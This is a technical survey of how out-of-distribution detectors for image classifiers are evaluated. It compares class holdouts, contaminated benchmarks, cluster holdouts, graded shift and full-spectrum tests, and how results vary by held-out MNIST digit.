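The Mahalanobis detector has a separate centre for every known class, unlike Deep SVDD. Its covariance matrix Σ describes how features vary within the classes, so a difference counts for less in directions where they vary a lot. Removing contaminated images from Species improved the FPR@95 by 25.6% for MSP and 33.2% for Mahalanobis. On Places, the gains were 19.6% and 26.3%. The contaminated images had therefore made both detectors look worse and hidden part of the difference between them.

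Choosing the unknown classes from the same collection doesn't always prevent this. The two sets of the Semantic Shift Benchmark come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes the 1,000 known classes, and about half their images show a known class. Some labels in that collection overlap in ways you can't see from their names. Images labelled "police dog", for example, mostly show German shepherds, which are a known class. Vaze and colleagues used these two sets to show that unknown classes closer in meaning to the known ones are harder to detect. Contamination is unlikely to explain that result, since the easy set is more contaminated than the hard one.

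MNIST largely avoids the problem of known classes appearing in the unknown data because each image contains only one digit, so a held-out 9 never has a 4 in the background. Using handwritten letters as the unknown data brings the problem back, because a capital O can look exactly like a 0.

For ImageNet, Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaned test set called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image by eye, with a classifier's five most likely known classes shown as a reminder, and dropped any image in which a known object was even partly visible. They see no way to automate this, because a program that could filter out the difficult cases would already solve the problem being tested. Many of the eleven detectors they tried did not consistently beat MSP on NINCO. The objection about collection quirks still applies to NINCO, because 35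 of its classes come from Species, whose photographs come from the nature website iNaturalist.

### What a holdout within one dataset misses

A class holdout requires training a new model for every split. Recalcati and colleagues note that it therefore can't be applied directly to existing models. Leaving out each ImageNet-1K class in turn would take 1,000 training runs.

Recalcati and colleagues used scenes from Places365 as known data and still took the unknown data from another dataset, ImageNet, but they sorted ImageNet's classes by meaning. A scene classifier that labels an ImageNet picture of an alp as "mountain" has given an acceptable answer, although a conventional test would treat the picture as unknown because it comes from a different dataset. Sorting the classes deals with such overlapping labels without retraining.

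A second limitation is that holding out a class doesn't test for other changes in a model's inputs. After training, the inputs may change because of new sensors or a new way of processing images, as Kozyra and Reinert (2026) point out in *TASTE*. A digit reader moved to another office may have to read images from a different scanner, digits written with different pens, and the occasional unfamiliar symbol. Holding out the 9 gives no information about the new scanner, so a detector that separates the 9s perfectly could still flag every image the scanner produces.

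Testing on images from another source is therefore useful even if, as Ahmed and Courville argue, a detector should not flag a change of scanner. The appropriate test then uses familiar digits from a new scanner and checks that the detector accepts them. Clothing pictures differ from the training digits in both source and class, so a high score on them could be due to either difference.

Wang and colleagues test the two changes separately because they think a system such as a self-driving car needs to detect both. They used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known data and the maximum logit score (MLS) as the detector. MLS uses a classifier's largest logit without turning it into a probability.

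| Test images | What changed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions of known classes | Appearance | 86.7% |
| ImageNet-C, artificially degraded images of known classes | Appearance | 67.9% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | Class | 80.3% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | Class | 75.1% |

MLS separated renditions of familiar objects from ordinary photographs better than it detected new classes, although contamination makes the last two figures approximate. Ahmed and Courville would count the flagged renditions as false alarms. A user who wants a warning whenever the classifier is likely to do worse might want some of them flagged.

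Kozyra and Reinert take a position between these two, in which a detector should respond to a change of appearance if it affects the model's output. Let p be the density of the training data and f a function that the model computes, such as the probability of its predicted class. Their detector, TASTE, computes

Lf(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f(x) gives the directions in which small changes to the input alter f the most, Δf(x) is the sum of f's second derivatives, and ∇log p(x) points towards more typical inputs. Under mild conditions this quantity averages zero over the training distribution. Over a changed distribution q it averages

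−E[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))], with x drawn from q

which is zero if the change moves inputs only in directions that leave f alone. For a model that predicts x₂ − x₁, adding the same amount to both inputs has no effect on the prediction, while raising one and lowering the other does. In their test of such a model, the TASTE score followed the prediction error, while a score based on the density p alone was nearly the same in every direction.

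Moving MNIST digits around inside a larger frame left both the classifier's accuracy and the TASTE score almost unchanged. Rotating the digits lowered accuracy and raised the score. A class holdout cannot test for this behaviour because it includes no harmless changes that a detector should ignore.

### Do the two kinds of test rank detectors alike?

If both kinds of test rank detectors in the same order, researchers could choose a detector using whichever test is easier to run. In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) mainly propose a way to divide data into folds, but their results also allow this comparison. They tested eight detectors on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of related classes. For the class holdout, they held out some classes from each group as unknown and trained on the rest. For the other tests, all 100 classes were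 known and the unknown images came from another dataset.

Mahalanobis is one of the eight detectors. GEN and Energy compute a score from the classifier's outputs, KNN measures the distance to the most similar training images, and NNGuide adjusts the classifier's confidence according to that similarity. fDBD estimates how far an image lies from the boundary between two predicted labels. Relation uses a graph of similarities between images, and the paper describes KLM as a density estimate. None of the eight used outliers for training in these runs. The table gives the share of unknown images caught at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over 100 repetitions.

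| Detector | Held-out classes | Textures | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Letters | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 40.1% | 74.9% | 46.3% | 41.2% | 24.9% | 19.0% |
| GEN | 34.5% | 55.9% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| Energy | 34.1% | 57.4% | 33.0% | 15.0% | 18.4% | 16.4% |
| KNN | 33.6% | 49.6% | 35.5% | 18.4% | 26.2% | 23.5% |
| NNGuide | 28.6% | 43.4% | 23.9% | 9.9% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
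| fDBD | 28.2% | 20.8% | 18.2% | 18.3% | 29.6% | 27.8% |
| Relation | 15.1% | 26.7% | 12.1% | 21.4% | 34.8% | 32.5% |
| KLM | 9.1% | 8.0% | 11.2% | 1.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Rank correlation with held-out classes | – | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.38 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The last row, calculated from the figures above it, is 1 when two tests put the detectors in the same order, around 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The detectors rank in almost the same order on Textures and TinyImageNet as on the held-out classes, but not on MNIST. Mahalanobis falls from first on the held-out classes, with 40%, to sixth of eight on MNIST, with 19%, while Relation rises from seventh, with 15%, to second, with 33%.

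The known data differ between the two kinds of test because the class holdout trains on fewer than 100 classes, which could explain some of the changes in rank. It can't be the main reason for the reordering on MNIST, though, because the Textures test also uses all 100 classes as known data and its ranking is close to the holdout's. All the networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, where they may have learned to recognize some of the held-out classes, so networks trained from scratch could give a different ranking.

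The table also shows that another dataset isn't always an easier test. Handwritten digits have nothing in common with the animals, plants and vehicles of CIFAR-100, and the paper classes them as far-OOD, yet five of the eight detectors caught a smaller share of the digits than of the held-out classes. The difficulty depends on the pair of datasets, since Mahalanobis caught 90% of the MNIST digits when CIFAR-10 was the known dataset. The layers a detector uses may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues found that some datasets, such as the house numbers, differ clearly from the known images in a network's early blocks but less so in later ones. A detector that uses only the final layers would miss much of the difference.

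Wang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of test. They trained small networks from scratch and measured AUROC in both. For the first kind, CIFAR-10 was the known data and six other datasets were the unknown data. For the second, they used four tests that held out classes, including one on CIFAR-10 with six classes known and four unknown. They report a strong correlation between the two sets of results. The table shows five of the eleven scoring rules they applied to ordinarily trained classifiers, with each rule's rank among the eleven.

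| Detector | Other datasets | Rank | Class holdouts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GODIN | 97.2% | 1 | 86.2% | 6 |
| Energy | 94.5% | 2 | 90.3% | 1 |
| MLS | 94.4% | 3 | 90.3% | 2 |
| MSP | 93.4% | 5 | 88.9% | 5 |
| SEM | 73.7% | 11 | 42.3% | 11 |

The same six rules ranked in the top six in both tests, and the rank correlation across all eleven was 0.83. But GODIN, which ranked first on other datasets, was only sixth on held-out classes, behind plain MSP. GODIN slightly alters each image before scoring it and rescales the classifier's outputs. SEM ranked last in both tests, though it did much better than guessing on the other datasets and worse than guessing on the held-out classes.

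Training on outliers helped in both tests, though less with held-out classes. With MLS, outlier exposure raised the average from 94.4% to 98.6% on the other datasets and from 90.3% to 93.6% on the class holdouts. On the TinyImageNet holdout, it lowered the score slightly, from 81.3% to 80.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of outlier exposure's success on the usual benchmarks to overlap between the training outliers and the unknown test data.

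The results in *TASTE* seem to suggest the opposite. Kozyra and Reinert compared ten detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that none was best on every kind of test. Energy had the highest AUROC on other datasets, at 85.2%, but scored 35.5% on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the classifier fail. The TASTE detector had the highest AUROC on adversarial images, at 61.4%, but was seventh on other datasets. On ImageNet, ViM had the highest AUROC on other datasets, at 94.3%, but scored only 37.6% on adversarial images.

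Both findings can hold because they concern different comparisons. Kozyra and Reinert did not hold out any classes. Their tests range from new objects to tiny deliberate changes in familiar ones, and there is little reason to expect a detector that does well on one to do well on the other. In both of the tests that Wang and colleagues compared, the unknown images show unfamiliar content, and averaging over several datasets reduces the effect of any one dataset's peculiarities. A correlation also covers all the detectors, so it can be high even when the best one differs between the tests, as happened with GODIN.

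Results on another dataset can therefore help to screen out poor detectors before a class holdout, provided that the dataset is similar in kind to the known data, as Textures and CIFAR-100 are both sets of colour photographs. They are much less reliable for choosing between good detectors. All the rankings above also use photographs as the known data, so they are weak evidence about which detector would best flag a held-out 9.

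## How does holding out a class differ from holding out samples that look alike?

Researchers choose the unknown data in a class holdout by label, but images with the same label can look very different, and images with different labels can look alike. Suppose a digit reader trains only on 1, 4 and 7, which people usually write with straight strokes, and none of its 7s has a bar across the stem. Four test images can then cover every combination of trained or held-out class and familiar or unfamiliar appearance.

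| | Looks familiar | Looks unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | An ordinary 7 | A 7 with a bar across the stem |
| **Unknown class** | A 9 that resembles a 4 | A round 0 |

The classifier should label the ordinary 7 as a 7, and the detector should accept it. The 0 has no correct label among 1, 4 and 7, so the detector should flag it, which should be fairly easy because the 0 is curved. The 9 has no correct label either, but it is much harder to flag because a 9 with an angular loop has nearly the same shape as a 4 with a closed top. The classifier should still label the crossed 7 as a 7, but researchers disagree about whether the detector should flag it.

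The two kinds of holdout treat the crossed 7 and the 9 in opposite ways. In a class holdout, the correct answers depend on the label, so flagging the crossed 7 is a false alarm and accepting the 9 is a miss. In a similarity-based holdout, they depend on appearance, so the detector should flag the crossed 7, which is now part of the held-out data, and accept the 9, which looks familiar.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In this invented example, a higher score means more anomalous.

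| Image | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Crossed 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 9 that resembles a 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Round 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AUROC, class holdout | 0.75 | 1 |
| AUROC, similarity-based holdout | 1 | 0.75 |

Detector A responds to unfamiliar shapes, and detector B responds to unfamiliar digits. Each ranks every pair correctly in one test but ranks one pair in four wrongly in the other.

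### Leaving out a cluster

MNIST's labels record only the digit, so a researcher who wants to hold out the crossed 7s has to find them by their appearance. Leave-one-cluster-out does this automatically. Meredig and colleagues devised it in 2018 to test how well models extrapolate when they predict the properties of materials. Applied to digits, it works like this:

1. Describe each image by a list of features, such as its pixel values or the activations inside a network.
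2. Group the images into clusters with similar features.
3. Remove one cluster from the training data, whatever labels its images have.
4. Train on the other clusters and test on the removed one.
5. Repeat until each cluster has had its turn.

A common method for the second step is k-means, which places k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each image to its nearest centre. Deep SVDD minimises a similar sum with a single centre.

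Urrea-Castaño and colleagues describe a general form of this procedure, group cross-validation, which keeps all members of a group on the same side of each split. It is a class holdout when the groups are classes and leave-one-cluster-out when they are clusters. Researchers sometimes hold out whole classes because they resemble the known ones. This is still a class holdout because every image with the chosen label is removed.

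A cluster of similar images can include several classes. Suppose one contains only the 4s with closed tops and the 9s with angular loops. Removing it leaves other 4s and 9s in the training data, so the classifier still learns both classes, and the test involves only a covariate shift. If the cluster instead contains all 1,000 test 9s and 400 of the 4s, the test mixes covariate shift with the shift from an unseen class. A detector that flags every 9 and no 4 would be perfect if only the 9s were held out, but here it would catch only 1,000 of the 1,400 images, or 71%.

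Researchers originally held out clusters of similar samples to test extrapolation, so they wanted the model to predict well on the removed cluster, whereas a detector should flag those images. A digit reader that accepts every crossed 7 and labels it correctly would pass the extrapolation test and fail the detector test.

The clusters depend on the features and the number of clusters the researcher chooses. Clustering on pixel values may group digits by slant or stroke thickness. Clustering on the features of a classifier trained on all ten digits will mostly group images by digit, because training has separated the digits, so removing a cluster comes close to removing a class. That classifier was also trained on the images that the test is supposed to treat as new.

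### Atypical samples as substitutes for unknown ones

Schlachter and colleagues also divide images by how typical they are, but they do this to train a detector rather than test one. Their method, intra-class splitting, first trains an ordinary classifier on the known digits. It then scores each training image by the classifier's output for the true digit, or 0 if the classifier predicted another digit. The lowest-scoring images count as atypical. On MNIST, with six known digits, they take the lowest 10%, or about 3,600 of 36,000 images.

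A new network then learns seven labels, the six digits and "unknown", with the atypical images serving as examples of "unknown". This alone would teach the network to reject real digits, so a second output layer has to assign every image, including the atypical ones, to its true digit. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_open + γ L_closed

L_open penalises mistakes over the seven labels, and L_closed penalises mistakes over the six digits. The constant γ sets the balance between the two losses, and Schlachter and colleagues used γ = 1. They discarded the second layer after training.

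The method is based on the assumption that a network which can separate typical from atypical 7s will also reject digits it has never seen. Training therefore treats some real 7s as unknown, but the test is a class holdout with four unknown digits, where rejecting a real 7 is a mistake. The method reached a balanced accuracy of 94.3% on MNIST, compared with 87.5% for the synthetic images of Neal and colleagues, so the assumption seems to hold reasonably well for digits.

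In Schlachter and colleagues' method, "atypical" means hard to classify, which isn't quite the same as unfamiliar. The classifier gives low scores to images near the border between two digits, such as a 4 that could pass for a 9, and many unknown digits are likely to fall there. A crossed 7 that it classifies with confidence would count as typical, however odd it looks. The choice of definition matters a great deal. An earlier version treated images as atypical if an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, reconstructed them badly. Its balanced accuracy on MNIST was only 82.7%. The researchers expected the classifier to do better because it uses the differences between the known classes.

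The share of atypical images also has to be moderate. At 1%, the network has too few examples to learn to reject anything, and at 75% it rejects too many known images.

### Grading images instead of dividing them

Any holdout needs a boundary between known and unknown data, but Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that no precise boundary exists. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. Using labels puts the boundary in odd places. For example, an "African bush elephant" counts as unknown to a model trained on the class "African elephant".

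They therefore measure how far each test image is from the known data, separately for content and appearance. The known data are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, and the test images come from ImageNet-21K. The measurement uses CLIP, which represents images and texts as lists of numbers in a shared space:

1. Multiply CLIP's features by a matrix W. The first half of the result describes the content of the image (the semantic part) and the second half its appearance (the covariate part).
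2. Learn W from short texts, which are easy to vary in one respect at a time.
3. Apply W to the images, and measure how far each test image lies from the known images in each half. Long and colleagues use the distance to the tenth-nearest known image, because the nearest may be a fluke.
4. Sort the distances into eight levels for content and eight for appearance, which gives 64 groups.

For the second step, take the texts "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". In the semantic half, the two dogs should be closer together than the two photos. Training minimises

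L = d(dog photo, dog sketch) − d(dog photo, cat photo) + α

where d is the distance between the semantic halves and α is a fixed margin. A matching formula for the covariate half brings the two photos together instead. Another term keeps W close to a rotation, so that no information is lost.

Each group serves in turn as the unknown data for a classifier trained on the 1,000 known classes. For each detector, Long and colleagues fit a straight line to its AUROC across the levels. The table gives the line's slope in points per level. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces in the network, and RankFeat removes the dominant pattern from the features before scoring.

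| Detector | Content, photographs | Appearance, photographs | Appearance, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | +6.6 | −2.2 | +1.7 |
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | −1.0 |

Most detectors respond mainly to content. MSP gains 5.6 points per level, or nearly 40 points between the lowest level and the highest. On photographs, an unusual appearance makes most detectors slightly worse, perhaps because it obscures the content. The generated images come in 51 styles, including cut paper and watercolour. On these images, a stronger style improves several detectors. Long and colleagues suspect that these detectors treat style as a sign of unknown data. The benchmark counts every graded image as unknown, so it does not penalise a detector for flagging a familiar object shown in cut paper.

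Familiar objects with a very unfamiliar look are also rare among the photographs. The group with the smallest shift in both content and appearance has 472,201 images. The group with the smallest shift in content and the largest in appearance has none, and the group with the next-largest shift in appearance has nine. The researchers therefore generated images, with 5,000 in each group.

The grades are only as reliable as CLIP. Using the covariate half alone, Long and colleagues classified 7.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so the half that should describe only appearance still contains some content. The grades would probably be less reliable for handwriting, because CLIP did poorly on MNIST in tests by Liznerski and colleagues.

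A mistake can also be harmful when the distance is small. A 9 that resembles a 4 would get a low grade for shift in content, but reading it as a 4 on a cheque changes the amount. By contrast, few users would mind if a classifier called an African bush elephant an African elephant.

### The class depends on the task

Whether a held-out digit belongs to an unknown class depends on the labels. Suppose the digits are labeled only as odd or even, and a researcher removes the 9s. The classifier still learns "odd" from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and "odd" is the right answer for a 9. In the table at the start of this section, the 9 would now belong with the crossed 7, as an unfamiliar example of a known class. To hold out a class, the researcher would have to remove all the odd digits. That would leave "even" as the only known class, and MSP can't work with one class.

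Another paper by the same group describes this dependence mathematically. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, consider a linear classifier with k known classes, each forming a Gaussian cloud around a centre μᵢ. They define the semantic difference space as all the directions in which the centres differ:

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

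Under mild training assumptions, the trained classifier's output provably responds only to changes within the subspace S. A detector that uses this output therefore can't detect a new class that differs from a known one only in directions outside S. With k classes, S has at most k − 1 dimensions. Training with ten digit labels allows up to nine dimensions, while training with only "odd" and "even" allows at most one, regardless of how many ways a 9 differs from the other digits.

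Real networks are not linear, and odd digits don't form a single cloud, so the theorem is only a rough guide to the digit example. Long and colleagues extend it to nonlinear models under further assumptions. They also tested the idea on photographs from 126 ImageNet dog classes, using 100 as known classes and holding out the other 26. One network learned the 100 known breeds under the single label "dog", along with 99 other classes, while the other learned them as 100 separate classes. The table gives the AUROC for telling held-out breeds from known ones.

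| Detector | One label for all dogs | A label for each breed |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Energy | 52.2% | 76.2% |
| KNN | 50.3% | 75.4% |
| GradNorm | 50.1% | 58.9% |

An AUROC of 50% here means that the detector is no more likely to flag a new breed than a familiar one. That is a failure if the program has to name breeds, but it is the desired result if the program only has to recognize dogs. The networks differed in more than their labels, since only the first trained on the 99 other classes, but the effect is large for most of the detectors.

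The labels also changed how the networks arranged their features. All the breeds overlapped with one label, but with separate labels the known breeds formed distinct groups and most held-out breeds lay in the gaps between them. Clustering a network's features may therefore recover its training classes, so a cluster holdout isn't necessarily independent of the labels.

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, in which a detector flags a new breed although its class is known. In their example, a model has to tell canines from felines, and its training data include cocker spaniels and Labradors but no Shih Tzus, so the detector may flag a Shih Tzu. They attribute this to poor sampling, and propose dividing the known data so that every breed appears in every fold and choosing the unknown data only from whole classes at the level the model has to label.

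The example is hypothetical. In the dog experiment, the detectors flagged the new breeds hardly more often than the known ones, but that network had trained on 100 breeds. A "dog" class learned from two breeds would cover much less variety. If a network learned an "odd" class from four digits, a detector might or might not flag a 9.

If the training data includes both crossed and uncrossed 7s, the researcher can be more confident that the test measures the detector's response to new digits. But the test can no longer show how the detector responds to an unfamiliar kind of 7.

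### Should a detector flag an unfamiliar example of a known class?

Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, say that an ideal detector should be sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift. On this view, it should accept the crossed 7. A classifier that can read an unfamiliar 7 is of little use if its detector rejects the image.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sensitivity-robustness dilemma" in detectors that examine small patches of an image. Fine detail helps such a detector distinguish a bucket from a basket, but also makes it respond to noise. In the digit reader, a detector sensitive enough to find the closed loop of a 9 may also respond to the bar on a crossed 7. Liu and colleagues try to avoid this by averaging the evidence over meaningful parts, such as a handle, and checking that the parts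 fit together.

Full-spectrum tests measure whether a detector has both qualities. Adaloglou and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues with the term. These tests use the same unknown data as a standard test, but add images of known classes with a changed appearance to the known data. A detector loses points for flagging these images. For the digit reader, the researcher would add crossed 7s to the known data.

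Guglielmo and Masana (2026) report results for both kinds of test in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. ReAct, ASH and the paper's own method, RAS, adjust a network's activations before computing the energy score. ReAct caps unusually high values. ASH removes most values and, in the version used here, scales up the rest. RAS replaces the values with a typical profile while keeping their order. The figures are average AUROCs over five unknown datasets.

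| Detector | ImageNet-200, standard | ImageNet-200, full-spectrum | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.5% | 59.0% | 84.0% | 66.7% |
| ReAct | 88.1% | 60.9% | 87.2% | 73.6% |
| RAS | 89.5% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 70.3% |
| ASH | 90.5% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 76.3% |

In the full-spectrum test, every detector loses 23 to 29 points on ImageNet-200 and 13 to 17 on ImageNet. On the hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, with ImageNet-200 as the known data, Energy scored 47.6%, which means it ranked a random image of a new class as more anomalous than a random image of a known class slightly less than half the time.

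The size of the loss depends partly on how many altered images the test contains. If a share w of the known images are ordinary, the full-spectrum AUROC is

AUROC = w × AUROC(ordinary) + (1 − w) × AUROC(altered)

where each term on the right compares the unknown images with one part of the known data. Suppose a detector separates unknown digits from ordinary known digits with an AUROC of 95%, but from crossed 7s with only 50%. If one known image in ten is a crossed 7, the result is 90.5%. If half of them are, it is 72.5%. AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of known to unknown images, but it does depend on the mixture within each side.

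The opposing view is that a detector should flag any input the model may get wrong, whatever the reason. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP for finding both misclassified and out-of-distribution images, and someone who relies on a digit reader may not care which kind of failure it is. If the classifier reads a crossed 7 as a 4, a warning is useful even though 7 is a known class.

Some evidence suggests that detectors respond more to the changes that cause errors. In their paper on semantic difference space, Long and colleagues trained networks to recognize 300 kinds of object in five styles, such as paintings and photographs, and tested them on the same objects in a sixth style. They repeated this with three different styles left out. The last two columns give the AUROC for telling the new style from the familiar ones.

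| New style | Accuracy, familiar styles | Accuracy, new style | MSP | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw (quick sketches) | 69.4% | 14.5% | 80.4% | 88.0% |
| Infograph | 73.9% | 21.9% | 76.2% | 82.7% |
| Clipart | 70.8% | 61.7% | 53.0% | 73.7% |

MSP flagged quick sketches most readily, and the classifier got most of those wrong. MSP hardly reacted to clipart, where the classifier's accuracy fell by only nine points. Someone who wants robustness would count the flagged sketches as false alarms, but someone who wants warnings of errors would welcome most of them. KNN did react to clipart, which is harder to justify for either purpose because the classifier was still right about most of those images. The comparison covers only three styles and doesn't show whether the detectors flagged the particular images that the classifier got wrong.

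### Choosing a holdout to suit the aim

Both sides of this dispute would flag the 9 that resembles a 4, because any label the classifier gives it will be wrong. They disagree only about samples from known classes. Suppose the digit reader receives 100 crossed 7s and misreads 20 of them. Its detector flags 30 of the 100, including 18 of the 20 misread ones.

| What the user wants flagged | Crossed 7s that should be flagged | Caught | False alarms |
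|---|---|---|---|
| New classes only | 0 | – | 30 of 100 |
| Anything that looks unfamiliar | 100 | 30 of 100 | – |
| Likely errors | 20 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 80 |

The first user would count all 30 flags as mistakes. The second would say the detector misses most of what it should catch, and the third would probably be satisfied.

A class holdout suits the first user if the held-out class is a real class in the task and the training data cover the usual variety within each known class. Adding crossed 7s to the known side of the test shows how many false alarms an unfamiliar writing style would cause. A cluster holdout suits the second user, who might want a person to check any form that looks unusual, even if the classifier would read it correctly.

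Neither holdout is enough for the third user. A class holdout tests whether the detector catches errors on new digits, but it doesn't test whether the detector catches errors on known digits. A cluster holdout can supply unfamiliar 7s, but it counts them all as images to flag, even those the classifier reads correctly. To measure what this user needs, the researcher has to record the classifier's answer for each image and count a flag as correct only when that answer was wrong.

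## How much does the result depend on which class is left out?

A detector's performance can depend heavily on which digit is held out. *Robust Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection via Adversarially Learned Continuous Noise Corruption* (Barker, Bhowmik and colleagues, 2023) lists results for several detectors with each MNIST digit left out in turn. GANomaly has an AUROC of 93% when the 2 is held out, but only 55% when the 9 is held out, which is barely better than guessing.

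### Which digits are hard

The detectors in the table don't use the digit labels. Each one learns to compress and rebuild images of the nine known digits, and a poor match between an image and its reconstruction suggests an unknown digit. ADAE pairs two autoencoders. The last detector, Barker and colleagues' own, is an autoencoder that learns to clean up noisy images while a second network learns to add the noise that is hardest to remove. The last column is calculated from the others.

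| Held-out digit | GANomaly | ADAE | Plain autoencoder | Autoencoder with learned noise | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 95% | 84% | 97% | 91% |
| 1 | 65% | 82% | 97% | 97% | 85% |
| 2 | 93% | 95% | 79% | 96% | 91% |
| 3 | 80% | 89% | 64% | 89% | 81% |
| 4 | 82% | 82% | 53% | 85% | 76% |
| 5 | 85% | 91% | 61% | 88% | 81% |
| 6 | 84% | 89% | 66% | 92% | 83% |
| 7 | 69% | 80% | 55% | 80% | 71% |
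| 8 | 87% | 93% | 71% | 93% | 86% |
| 9 | 55% | 63% | 57% | 76% | 63% |
| Average | 79% | 86% | 69% | 89% | 81% |

The choice of digit matters somewhat more here than the choice of detector. The averages run from 63% to 91% across digits and from 69% to 89% across detectors. The 9 is the hardest digit for three of the four detectors and the third-hardest for the plain autoencoder.

Results for the digit 1 vary more between detectors. It is the second-hardest digit for GANomaly and the easiest for the plain autoencoder. The rank correlation between the two detectors' difficulty rankings is only 0.39 across all ten digits, but it rises to 0.80 without the 1, so their rankings of the other nine digits are similar.

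Barker and colleagues also tested their detector with only one digit known, and it averaged 98.9%, about ten points more than with one digit left out. The drop that Liznerski and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 therefore also occurs on MNIST, at least for this detector.

### Two measures in one chart

The early results need careful reading because researchers have compared figures that measure different things. *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Foo and colleagues, 2018) trained on 80% of the images of the nine known digits, then tested on the other 20% and every image of the held-out digit. It reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision. *GANomaly* (Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2018) took its MNIST results for other detectors from that paper and plotted them beside AUROCs for its own detector. GANomaly scores highest on every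 digit in that chart, but the chart mixes two measures with different baselines.

Barker and colleagues list the detector by Zenati and colleagues with scores of 78% when the 0 is left out, 40% for the 7, 35% for the 9 and 29% for the 1. They label these scores as AUROC, but the scores may be the areas under the precision-recall curve that Zenati and colleagues originally reported. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. It gives a precision-recall area of about 36% here, because with MNIST's 70,000 images the test has about 7,000 unknown images and 12,600 known ones. The detector did worse than guessing on the 1 by either measure. On the 9, it did about as well as guessing if the score is a precision-recall area, and much worse if it is an AUROC.

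The same list gives a variational autoencoder, which represents each image by a probability distribution over codes, only 10% on both the 1 and the 9. That figure can't be an average precision on a test set with this mix. The 1s make up so much of the set that even a detector that ranked every known image as more anomalous than every 1 would score about 20%. Zenati and colleagues took this detector's results from An and Cho's *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* (2015), so a different mix of images could explain the low figure.

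*Fence GAN* (2019) offers a cleaner check on GANomaly because it reran that detector and compared all the detectors by area under the precision-recall curve. It still reports that the earlier methods do badly on 1, 7 and 9. Its own detector stayed accurate on these digits and was the best on nine of the ten digits.

### Why a simple digit can escape

Digits such as 1 and 7 consist of strokes that also occur in other digits. A network that has learned to draw the stem of a 4 or a 9 can probably draw a 1 as well, even if it has never seen one. Detectors that rely on reconstruction assume that it can't. Zenati and colleagues, for example, use the score

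A(x) = α‖x − G(E(x))‖₁ + (1 − α)L_D(x)

where E compresses the image x into a code, G rebuilds an image from the code, and L_D comes from the network that tells real images from generated ones. With α set to 0.9, the first term has most of the weight. It adds up the differences between the image and its reconstruction, pixel by pixel.

This sum also tends to be lower for images with little ink. Suppose a known 8 covers 150 pixels and the network rebuilds 10% of them wrongly, while an unknown 1 covers 50 pixels and the network rebuilds 20% of them wrongly. If each wrong pixel adds one to the score, the 8 scores 15 and the 1 scores 10. The detector ranks the 8 as more anomalous, although the network's error rate on the 1 is twice as high.

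*Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity* (2018) notes that digits such as 8 have more complex shapes and vary more than 1 and 7. Two ordinary examples of a complex class can differ more from each other than a simple anomaly differs from a simple known class. The paper suggests this as a plausible reason why anomaly detection with neural networks had given disappointing results.

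A detector with more capacity may do worse, because it can rebuild more shapes. Tonnaer held out the 7 and trained variational autoencoders with codes of different lengths. The scores of the 7s overlapped almost completely with those of the known digits when each code had 32 numbers, and separated better when it had two. In *Deep Visual Anomaly detection with Negative Learning* (2021), an ordinary reconstruction network rebuilt digits absent from its training data very well, and its average AUROC was 49%.

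However, a detector can still catch an unknown digit that it reconstructs well. Akcay and colleagues found that GANomaly rebuilt 2s it had never seen, yet 2 is the digit it detects best in the table above. GANomaly compresses the image, rebuilds it, compresses the result again and scores the difference between the two codes, not between the pixels. The codes can differ even when the two images look alike.

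Simplicity also doesn't explain the plain autoencoder's 97% on the 1. Barker and colleagues trained with a loss that compares the frequencies in an image, such as sharp edges and broad patches, and this loss may treat a thin stroke differently from one that sums over pixels. Training details seem to matter too. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (2023) reports a rerun of GANomaly that did better than the original on the 1 and slightly worse on 3 to 7. The 1 can therefore be called a hard digit only for a particular detector trained in a particular way.

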